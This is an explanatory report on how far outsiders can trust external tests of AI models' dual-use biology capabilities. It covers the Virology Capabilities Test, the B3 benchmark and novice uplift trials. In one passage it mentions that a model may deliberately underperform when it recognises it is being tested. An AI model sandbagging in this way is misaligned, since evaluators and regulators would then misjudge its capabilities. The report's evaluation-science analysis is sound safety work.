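# Credibility of external evaluations of AI dual-use biological capabilities

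## What is tested, by whom, and when an outsider can believe the result

An external evaluation of an AI system is a test that an organisation other than the system's developer designs or runs. In biology, these tests look for dual-use capabilities, meaning knowledge or skill that serves legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models trained on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, have had less scrutiny. When Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, they knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of such a model.

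If a model looks very capable in biology in tests, its developer may make it decline certain requests from the public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explained. In 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Other researchers, legislators and the public often see only part of the evidence behind such decisions, because test questions, methods and results can be hazardous or commercially confidential.

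### Three different claims

Discussions of AI and biology often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model contains relevant knowledge, that it improves what a person can do, and that it raises the risk of an attack.

For testing purposes, a model knows something if it reliably gives correct answers about it. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve with other tools, usually the internet. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found has knowledge but provides no uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label because the word can mislead by suggesting an improvement before anyone has measured one.

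The gap between knowing how to do a procedure and being able to do it is easiest to see in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure over about three days. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group.

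These numbers are too small to establish an effect. If the model had made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would still have fallen in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The pilot is more useful for showing why good written answers are weak evidence of practical help. In preparatory runs, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, and users of o1 complained that its long replies slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues use the term "real uplift" only for cases where the AI raises an untrained person's practical skill to competence.

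Real uplift would not be enough for an attack, which also requires a person who wants to carry one out, the necessary materials, and success at steps outside the laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out that biological attacks remain extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year. This is only partly reassuring, because few people have both the motive and the skill, and AI might enlarge that group. Most evaluations examine the laboratory part of the problem. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models for biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an international expert review, accordingly found substantial uncertainty about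 how much these capabilities increase real-world risk, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports.

Reassuring results need the same care as alarming ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right that they cannot show safety, since a low score may only mean that the evaluator failed to bring out what the model can do. But many biological tests cannot show danger on their own either. A high score on a set of questions shows that the model has knowledge, and concluding that it is dangerous also requires premises about who would use it and what else they would need.

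### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories. An evaluator can put the same questions to many models and interpret their scores against a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. This makes benchmarks good for comparing models and supporting claims about their knowledge, but benchmarks do not test whether a person could understand the answers and act on them.

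Even the claim about knowledge can fail. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check "construct validity" (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure). It also warns that a model may score higher on questions that were in its training data than on new ones, and that the convenience of automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score.

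An agentic task gives the model a goal and a set of software tools and lets it work through many steps by itself. This is worth testing because specialised biological software has so far been hard for non-specialists to use. A reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched the web database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could make little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to operate such tools on a user's behalf within a few years. An agentic test can show whether a model has removed that obstacle, though only for work done on a computer. The result also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools, and outsiders may know little about that software. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, rates OpenAI's agentic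 biology tests as promising but lists their methodology as unpublished.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the part of an adversary and question the model freely, so they can pursue a surprising answer and notice problems that nobody had written a question about. The result is their judgement. According to Zhang, the emerging view in exercises with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model multiplied a researcher's efforts but could not generate truly novel insights. Experts with more time or different backgrounds might have concluded otherwise, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they would have. The term also covers attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which show whether a user can reach a capability but not how great that capability is.

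A human uplift trial directly tests the claim about performance. Researchers give one group of people access to the model, withhold it from a comparable group, and set both the same tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes such trials as matching the real risks more closely than benchmarks do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, compares studies whose samples range from eight people to 527 teams. An eight-person laboratory study found no evidence of uplift, while another trial reported a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The tasks, participants and models differed, so these results do not measure the same quantity and averaging them would not be meaningful.

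Uplift trials also have limits. For safety, participants must work on a harmless stand-in, so the results apply to dangerous work only as far as the two are alike. The task must also be hard enough, because if most people succeed without the model, as Romero-Severson and colleagues found with their own procedure, the trial cannot detect uplift. Finally, a model may underperform if it recognises that it is in a trial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in the results for Opus 4.6.

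### Who evaluates, and for what purpose

Non-profits such as SecureBio carry out much of the public work. Companies sell evaluation as a service or take part in research, and academics often work with both non-profits and companies. For example, Scale AI, a company, ran one trial of novices with SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. Governments also have their own evaluation bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Governments can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons. In October 2024, a US memorandum directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of biological threats from AI. Classified evaluations may be better tests, but the public can inspect almost nothing about them.

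These organisations do different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's work. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In a biological example from the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer might ask whether questions about pathogens test the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims by methods the assessor chooses. This can expose mistakes that rerunning the same tests would repeat, and a finding is stronger when different methods agree. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biologists who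 design a test for its internal use.

The distinction also matters to outsiders, though the Forum does not explain how. An expert who supplements a developer's team may improve the evidence considerably without giving anyone else a second opinion. When a developer writes in a model report (the document it publishes about a model's tests and risks) that "external experts" took part, those experts could have served any of the three functions.

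It also leaves open whether the experts were independent. An evaluator can be external to the developer without being free to work independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and other resources. The paper adds that evaluators need the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so.

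An external evaluator can still fall short of this. Anthropic has named Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, a role that places outside staff inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. Accenture's findings may still be correct, but these ties give readers reason to want more than its assurance. A public institute can fall short too. In a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes, Kenya's institute designed tasks and translated test data, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models itself.

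### What makes a finding credible

For an evaluation to be credible, readers must be able to tell what the evaluator measured and must have some reason beyond the evaluator's word to believe the result. A vague report fails the first requirement even if it is honest, and a precise report can still fail the second if nobody else is in a position to contradict it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends disclosure that lets readers assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, lets other evaluators replicate it.

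Scientists usually meet both demands by publishing their materials, methods and data in full, so that anyone who doubts the result can repeat the work. This is not always possible with hazardous biology.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the problem its standard name. An information hazard is a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". One of Bostrom's examples is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will return. Extending the example, suppose the owners hire an inspector who finds a window that does not lock. Identifying the window in the report would let any neighbour verify the fault, but it would also tell burglars how to get in. To protect the house, the inspector could report only "a weakness", but the neighbours would then have to trust the inspector.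 An evaluator who holds difficult questions about dangerous biology and their correct answers is in much the same position.

Bostrom also described an attention hazard, in which drawing notice to a potent idea increases risk even though the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a prominent warning shortens the search. Trying to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that saying less is always safer.

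Besides limiting hazards, evaluators keep questions private so that developers do not train models on them, and developers withhold details to protect trade secrets. Zhang observes that opacity may reduce information hazards while making it harder for others to verify the quality of a test or compare its findings. The UK AI Security Institute describes the Canadian position as favouring maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which sensitive datasets stay private. Detailed rules on what to withhold are more recent.

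### Five questions to put to any evaluation

The two parts of credibility become easier to assess when a reader breaks them down into questions about a particular test.

1. Does the test bear on real harm? The answer depends on a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what route, and which AI capability would help. Help that transforms a beginner's prospects may be worthless to an expert. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some describe the people they worry about (G42's policy refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience"), while those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia contain no such description.

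2. Did the evaluator have enough access? Models often refuse questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal can look like ignorance. A serious test of capability may therefore need a helpful-only model, a version without learned refusals or external filters. It also needs good elicitation: the prompts, tools, settings and training that bring out what a model can do. All this takes time, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite reports of developers restricting information about their models and demanding very fast results. A finding of "no concerning capability" deserves little weight if the evaluator had a few days with a model that kept refusing.

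3. Who paid, and who controlled the text? According to Kalkar and colleagues, external evaluations typically happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions them, and in both cases the developer sets the terms. Publication is the most contested of these. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with negotiations over embedded evaluators, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions: evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, although it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. The talks were not specifically about biology. They do show why a reader needs to know who could change a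 report, as well as who wrote it.

4. What was disclosed? At a minimum a reader needs to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, on what kind of task, with what settings, and against which human baseline. Omissions matter too, because an evaluator who states that some results are missing, and why, allows the reader to discount the rest accordingly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions under test, so a report that leaves these out cannot support any definite conclusion. Researchers have begun to turn such expectations into formal reporting criteria.

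5. Can anyone else check it? Repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes are often difficult to obtain. There are partial substitutes. An evaluator can offer managed access, releasing sensitive material only to applicants who have passed vetting, or an independent party can publish an attestation that it has seen and checked what the public cannot. Either one moves the reader's trust from the evaluator to someone else, and is worth only as much as that person's competence and freedom to disagree.

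## The Virology Capabilities Test: a benchmark whose questions are restricted

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how much outside readers can learn about an evaluation whose questions are not public. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and AI developers use it widely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that each company reported a result from some version of the VCT in the spring of 2025. None of those reports included a sample question.

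### What the test contains and how experts did on it

Jasper Götting of SecureBio and eight co-authors published the test in 2025. Many of its 322 questions include images, and most ask the test-taker to identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure by picking the true statements from a list. According to SecureBio, the questions concern virology methods with dual-use potential. The designers left out both general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

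Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which were meant to be relevant to practical work and to have answers that nobody could find on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* The questions do seem hard to look up. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Scale AI ran with SecureBio, which gave 60 of the questions to people without a scientific background and allowed up to an hour and a half for each. Participants who could use only the internet got 5% right, close to what blind guessing would achieve.

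The human baseline comes from about three dozen leading experts, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Each took only part of the test, with questions from their own sub-areas of virology. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. On average they got 22.1% right.

The 22% is low for specialists answering questions in their own fields, and the test conditions explain some of the shortfall. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague and spend more than half an hour on the problem. Hindustan Times reported that teams of top virologists perform about as well as models that score 55% to 61%. If that is right, the 22% describes experts working alone and in a hurry, and the profession as a whole knows a good deal more. Epoch AI also noted that the questions are so specialised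 that they approach the limits of expert consensus, so some of the experts' answers that were marked wrong may have been defensible. The scoring rule explains much of the remaining shortfall.

### How the scoring works

SecureBio recommends a "multiple-response" format. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer that lets anyone download its model, gives the rule as a formula:

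Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. A model that finds three of four true statements therefore scores 0 on that question.

Suppose a question has five statements. If the test-taker knows that exactly one is right, a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 5. If any combination of one or more statements may be right, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers, so a blind guess at the exact set succeeds 1 time in 31, or about 3%. With four statements the chance is 1 in 15, and with ten it is 1 in 1,023.

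The rule also lowers the scores of knowledgeable people. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). A score of 52% requires 88% accuracy on each statement. These figures are only illustrative, since real questions vary in length and real errors are not independent. But they show that the experts may well have been right about most statements, and that a model with more than twice their score could be making about half as many errors. Zhang and colleagues supplemented the exact-match score with a partial-credit score based on how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct set.

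The test's format can change what a reader concludes about a model. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, its model report listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and the earlier o1 on a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier single-answer version may have become saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it.

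This is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format was not the only difference. Saturation at 59% would also mean that no model could answer about four in ten of the single-answer questions, which seems a lot for questions that experts had reviewed. Chance could also have contributed. On a test of about 320 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of nearly three points, so a true gap of five points between two models could appear as zero in one test and nine in another. The safer conclusion is that equal scores on the single-answer version do not show equal ability, and that scores in the two formats are not comparable.

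That second mistake is easy to make because the expert baseline exists only for the harder format. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave single-answer results without a human comparison. Reed and colleagues redrew the company's chart with expert scores added to make the results easier to interpret, and noted that the experts had taken the harder version of VCT. A reader who missed that note would overestimate the model's lead.

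Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described VCT as "saturated" because the model had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

### Why scores published in 2026 differ

By the summer of 2026 the test had existed in at least three versions: an early variant, sometimes reported under the test's former name, VMQA; the 322-question version; and VCT-V2, released in July 2026 with 279 questions. Three results from that year are less comparable than they look because they were obtained under different conditions.

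| | GPT-5.5 pre-release checkpoint | "Latest models" | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 52.0% | 55% to 61% | 52% |
| Source | SecureBio | Hindustan Times | Reflection AI |
| Questions | All 322, with images | Version not given | 107 text-only questions from VCT-V2 |
| Tools | None listed | Not given | None |
| Refusals | None occurred | Not given | Counted as wrong answers |
| Scoring | Exact set | Not given | Exact set |
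| Expert baseline | 22.1% | 22% | 21.1% |

The models answered different questions, so their matching scores of 52% don't show that independent testers agree. Beam may have had the easier set. On three of SecureBio's other tests, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a version of the model saved before its release) scored about 4 to 15 points higher than Beam, so a tie here is unexpected. Models may find the text-only questions easier than those with images, although experts did not. The revision of the test between the two dates could also have contributed.

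Hindustan Times reported the range of 55% to 61% directly after a score for AI-assisted novices from the Scale AI trial, but gave no source for the range. The range appears to conflict with SecureBio's statement, after tests in April 2026, that 52.0% on the full question set was higher than the score of any other leading model it had tested. Newer models, the text-only subset or a different scoring rule could each explain the difference. Without knowing the reason, nobody can use the two figures to show that models have improved.

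Refusals did not affect the GPT-5.5 result, because OpenAI's filter for biological content was off during the test and the model answered every question. The score therefore reflects what the checkpoint could do, which may be more than the public could have got from the released product. Reflection AI did not count refusals separately on this test, so a refusal was scored the same as a wrong answer. Refusals can change a score substantially, since Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on another of SecureBio's tests.

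The experts could use the internet, but neither developer's model appears to have had search tools. The models' lead over the experts is therefore more impressive, and the scores may understate what a user could get from the same model with web access.

Some differences in scores come from small formatting details. Reflection AI instructed models to answer in a set pattern, and some models copied a stray dollar sign from the pattern into their answers. The scoring software treated answers with the sign as missing, so Reflection AI removed it before scoring. A tester who missed this would have published lower scores for those models, even though their knowledge of virology was the same.

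SecureBio reported its result as 52.0% ± 0.3% after at least ten runs. A margin that narrow can only reflect variation between runs. It excludes the uncertainty from the choice of these 322 questions, which could be nearly three points. For the 107 questions in Reflection AI's test, that uncertainty could be nearly five points. Beam tied for third place among the 13 models in that test, but the leader was only 4.4 points ahead, so the ranking at the top means little.

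### What a high score means

Even if all these conditions are known and the score is accurate, what it implies about risk is a separate question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examined the biological tests of eight developers after Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In its view, a poor score on a benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks almost never capture the complications of real work.

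Epoch AI considered VCT substantially more informative than two other benchmarks that developers often use, WMDP and one part of LAB-Bench, a general test of skills for biology research. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many of which resemble science quiz questions. In the LAB-Bench part, the model must find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Those errors may not resemble the ones people make, and someone trying to do harm could look up the correct protocol. Epoch AI also granted that a VCT score above the expert baseline gives some support to the idea that a model could help an amateur.

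The test's designers justify it by the kind of knowledge it targets, which SecureBio describes as the fundamental, visual and "tacit" knowledge that practical work in a virology laboratory requires. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and seldom write down. Working out why an experiment failed takes experience that published protocols don't provide, and a novice has no experienced colleague to ask. A model that can diagnose failed experiments would therefore supply something that a search engine does not.

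This is a good argument about know-how that people can put into words. Epoch AI distinguishes such know-how from "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill gained by repeating a task, which a written question cannot test. Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons often regard physical skill as the real barrier. Epoch AI replies that virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles, and that sceptics who stress tacit knowledge in general should still take high VCT scores seriously.

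A written question also leaves out some of what a novice must do. Whoever wrote it has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which facts matter and described them accurately. A beginner in a laboratory may fail at any of these steps and so ask the model the wrong question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a 2026 report of a laboratory trial, similarly concludes that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments.

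Listing the possible answers does not clearly make the test easier. According to Epoch AI, the designers found that models scored lower in the multiple-response format than when they wrote out an answer in full, even though the list includes the correct explanations. This is probably because the format requires them to judge every statement.

The other half of Epoch AI's argument, that a low score is reassuring, fails if refusals or poor elicitation hid what the model can do. Working virologists also average only 22% on the test, so a person can be competent in the laboratory and still score badly. Likewise, a model with a modest score might still be useful to someone who has other sources of help.

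Epoch AI did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. It still judged Anthropic's precautions largely justified, because the tests could no longer rule this out. This seems the right way to use a high VCT score, which removes a reason for confidence that a model is safe but doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

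Keeping the questions private limits the information hazard. The designers had already excluded overtly hazardous material, so a single question should do little damage. But a collection of several hundred expert answers to practical problems in dual-use virology could be more useful to someone intending harm.

Privacy also protects the test from contamination, the leak of test items into a model's training data. This is a realistic worry, because during the Scale AI trial a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Contamination can be reason enough for secrecy. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of data analysis in biology, released 3 of its 97 tasks and held back the other 94 to keep the test useful for future models.

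Although the VCT questions are restricted, some people outside SecureBio have had access to them. Participants in the Scale AI trial saw some of the questions after agreeing not to share them, and Reflection AI ran the text-only questions on its own model and twelve others. A developer that has the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether it did. In this respect, a result SecureBio obtained itself is stronger evidence than one a developer reports about its own model.

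The main drawback of restricting the questions is that outsiders cannot check the answers. This matters more than usual because the exact-match rule magnifies errors in the answer key. If the key were wrong about only 2% of statements, roughly one in ten five-statement questions would penalise a model for a perfect answer. Epoch AI argued that, given the designers' extensive review, it is implausible that as many as half of the questions contain errors. That still leaves a wide range of possible error rates, and an independent virologist without access to the questions cannot narrow it.

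Outsiders also cannot judge how closely the questions resemble the problems a malicious novice would face. They cannot see what changed when the test went from 322 questions to 279, so they cannot tell whether scores from before and after the revision are comparable. Reed and colleagues propose publishing one example with the sensitive details removed. This would reveal little to an attacker and barely contaminate the benchmark. It would help readers understand what kind of task the test involves, though it could not show whether the answers to the other questions are correct.

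### A benchmark with published methods

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3, avoids some of these problems by having no answer key. Its designers, at the companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, described it in three papers. The first divides the path to a biological attack into categories, elements, tasks and queries. The second explains how the team turned these into prompts and kept those that a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. The third, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), tests the resulting 1,010 prompts on one model.

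The prompts ask for long, open-ended answers, which experts must grade. Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations by terrorists and states reviewed 942 answers. They rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and hazard from 0 to 10, and also judged its novelty and how likely a user would be to accept it. Accuracy averaged 7.3, completeness 4.8 and hazard 3.4. One in ten answers scored at least 6 on all three scales, and one in a hundred at least 8. The team concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ or A-, depending on how cautious the reader is.

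This design covers more of the route to harm than VCT does, including parts that are not biological. It also addresses a limitation of tests that avoid dangerous organisms. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the public literature on such organisms differs from the literature on harmless ones, so a model's ability with one group may not predict its ability with the other. But nobody used the model to carry out a task, so the team could only infer uplift from high ratings on prompts that search engines handle badly.

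Outside readers can find inconsistencies in the third paper's results only because it publishes its rating scales, thresholds and formulas in full. One measure counts an answer as worrying if experts rated it hazardous, or rated it both accurate and complete. Overall, 47.6% of answers met the lower threshold on this measure, but the lowest figure in the breakdown into nine categories is 75.9%. An overall rate cannot be lower than the rate in every category, so either the two tables use different definitions or one of them is wrong. The formula for the combined risk score also doesn't match the reported results. As printed, it multiplies the hazard rating by the ratings for accuracy and completeness, which would give a typical answer a score near 300, but the reported average is 33. Adding the two parts instead would give about 35 before the final adjustments, so the multiplication sign is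 probably a misprint. These errors may not change the conclusion about the model, but the 47.6% figure is used in the model's overall grade.

Other choices are harder to check. The team discarded any rating too far from the median for that answer, which makes the experts look more unanimous than they were. Ackerman and colleagues report that this moved the medians by less than 2%, but a different panel might have graded differently. By contrast, anyone who has the VCT questions and uses the same settings should get nearly the same score.

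The lack of an answer key does not fully protect B3 from contamination. If the prompts leaked, a developer could commission its own answers or train the model to refuse those particular prompts, and the test would then give a misleading picture of how the model handles other requests. The B3 team expects contamination to be prevented because there are no correct answers online for a model to learn, but that conclusion is too strong.

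Finally, the team withheld the name of the model. Anyone could download it and it refused few of the prompts, so the team feared that naming it would lead malicious users to it. VCT results, by contrast, are published with the model's name but without the questions. The B3 pilot explains the method in detail, but an outside group cannot repeat the evaluation on the same model to see whether its own experts would agree.

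## Two trials of novices with AI help: one in a laboratory, one at a computer

In February 2026, two research teams published trials of how much AI helps novices with biology. In the laboratory trial, people with AI help completed a set of procedures no more often than people who had only the internet. In the computer trial, novices with AI help were reportedly 4.16 times more accurate. Despite the apparent conflict, the two results are compatible, given what each team measured and how precisely.

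### From a classroom exercise to controlled studies

In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about three groups of non-scientists used chatbots and obtained relevant dual-use information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* points out that nobody attempted the same exercise without a chatbot. The exercise therefore could not show whether a search engine would have worked just as well.

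In early 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

Such a result does not show that AI made no difference. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If RAND's teams were split about evenly, the study had 80% power only for an effect large enough to put the average AI-assisted team ahead of about 93% of the teams without AI. It could easily have missed a smaller effect.

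OpenAI's study from the same period was larger, with 50 experts and 50 students. The threshold framework's table of earlier studies lists it as a randomised trial of GPT-4 that found at most mild uplift, which was "not significant after correction". The framework's main text contradicts the table, saying that OpenAI's evaluations had no control groups. A team that measures many outcomes will probably find a few differences by chance, so researchers often correct for this by demanding stronger evidence for each. The common Bonferroni method divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so with ten outcomes, each needs a p-value below 0.005. The correction is contentious because it makes real effects easier to miss, even as it reduces false alarms.

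*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that uplift research should reverse the usual priorities and guard more against missed effects than false alarms, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse. It recommends 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter, lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values with the size and uncertainty of every effect. The advice on publication seems right because it lets readers apply their own standard, but they need to see every outcome. If AI had no effect on ten independent outcomes, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05.

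From the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about statistics. They argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail where each person succeeds or fails. Their own results show why this approach is appealing. On the first attempt, nine of the ten participants completed the first day's work. The groups differed on the second day, when one of the four remaining internet users and three of the five AI users completed the work. All four then finished the third day.

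Knowing where people fail helps anyone designing safeguards, but the groups were too small to show that AI caused the difference. In groups this small, a single counting error matters. The pilot's stated total for the internet group after two attempts is three successes, but one person succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, for a total of two.

### How the laboratory trial worked

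*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a much larger laboratory trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

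Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, Active Site used benign materials and did not let the product of one task feed into the next. It gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Unlike the experts at Los Alamos, Active Site's staff gave no technical help, only safety training.

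An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, at a time fixed in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI. Two couriers collected coded samples and mixed those from both groups before assessment, so the assessors did not know who had used it. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Four members of that group still reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

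Active Site pre-registered the trial, publicly recording its main outcome before participants began. That outcome was completion of all three middle tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Pre-registration prevents a team from choosing its most striking result as the main outcome after seeing the data. Active Site registered its detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

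Active Site replaced its planned statistical test because too few people had succeeded for it to be reliable. After the laboratory work ended, it lowered the success threshold for virus production by a factor of five to match what its own staff could achieve. The analysts were still blind to the groups, so they could not have chosen these changes to favour either one, but the lower threshold makes "success" less demanding than the team first intended.

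The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of AI developers, funded Active Site's trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff at several AI companies helped with design and operations. Active Site reports that its funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and its researchers declared no competing interests. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Blinding and pre-registration made it difficult to distort the result, but they could not guarantee that a more alarming result would have been made public.

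An institutional review board, which protects research participants, approved the protocol and its amendments. The advisory board included specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security.

### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, called the risk ratio, is 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

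The width of that interval is the main finding. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the interval implies a success rate with AI of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. AI might have made people much less likely to finish, perhaps by distracting or misleading them, or it might have more than doubled their chances. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes, because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have been 1.18.

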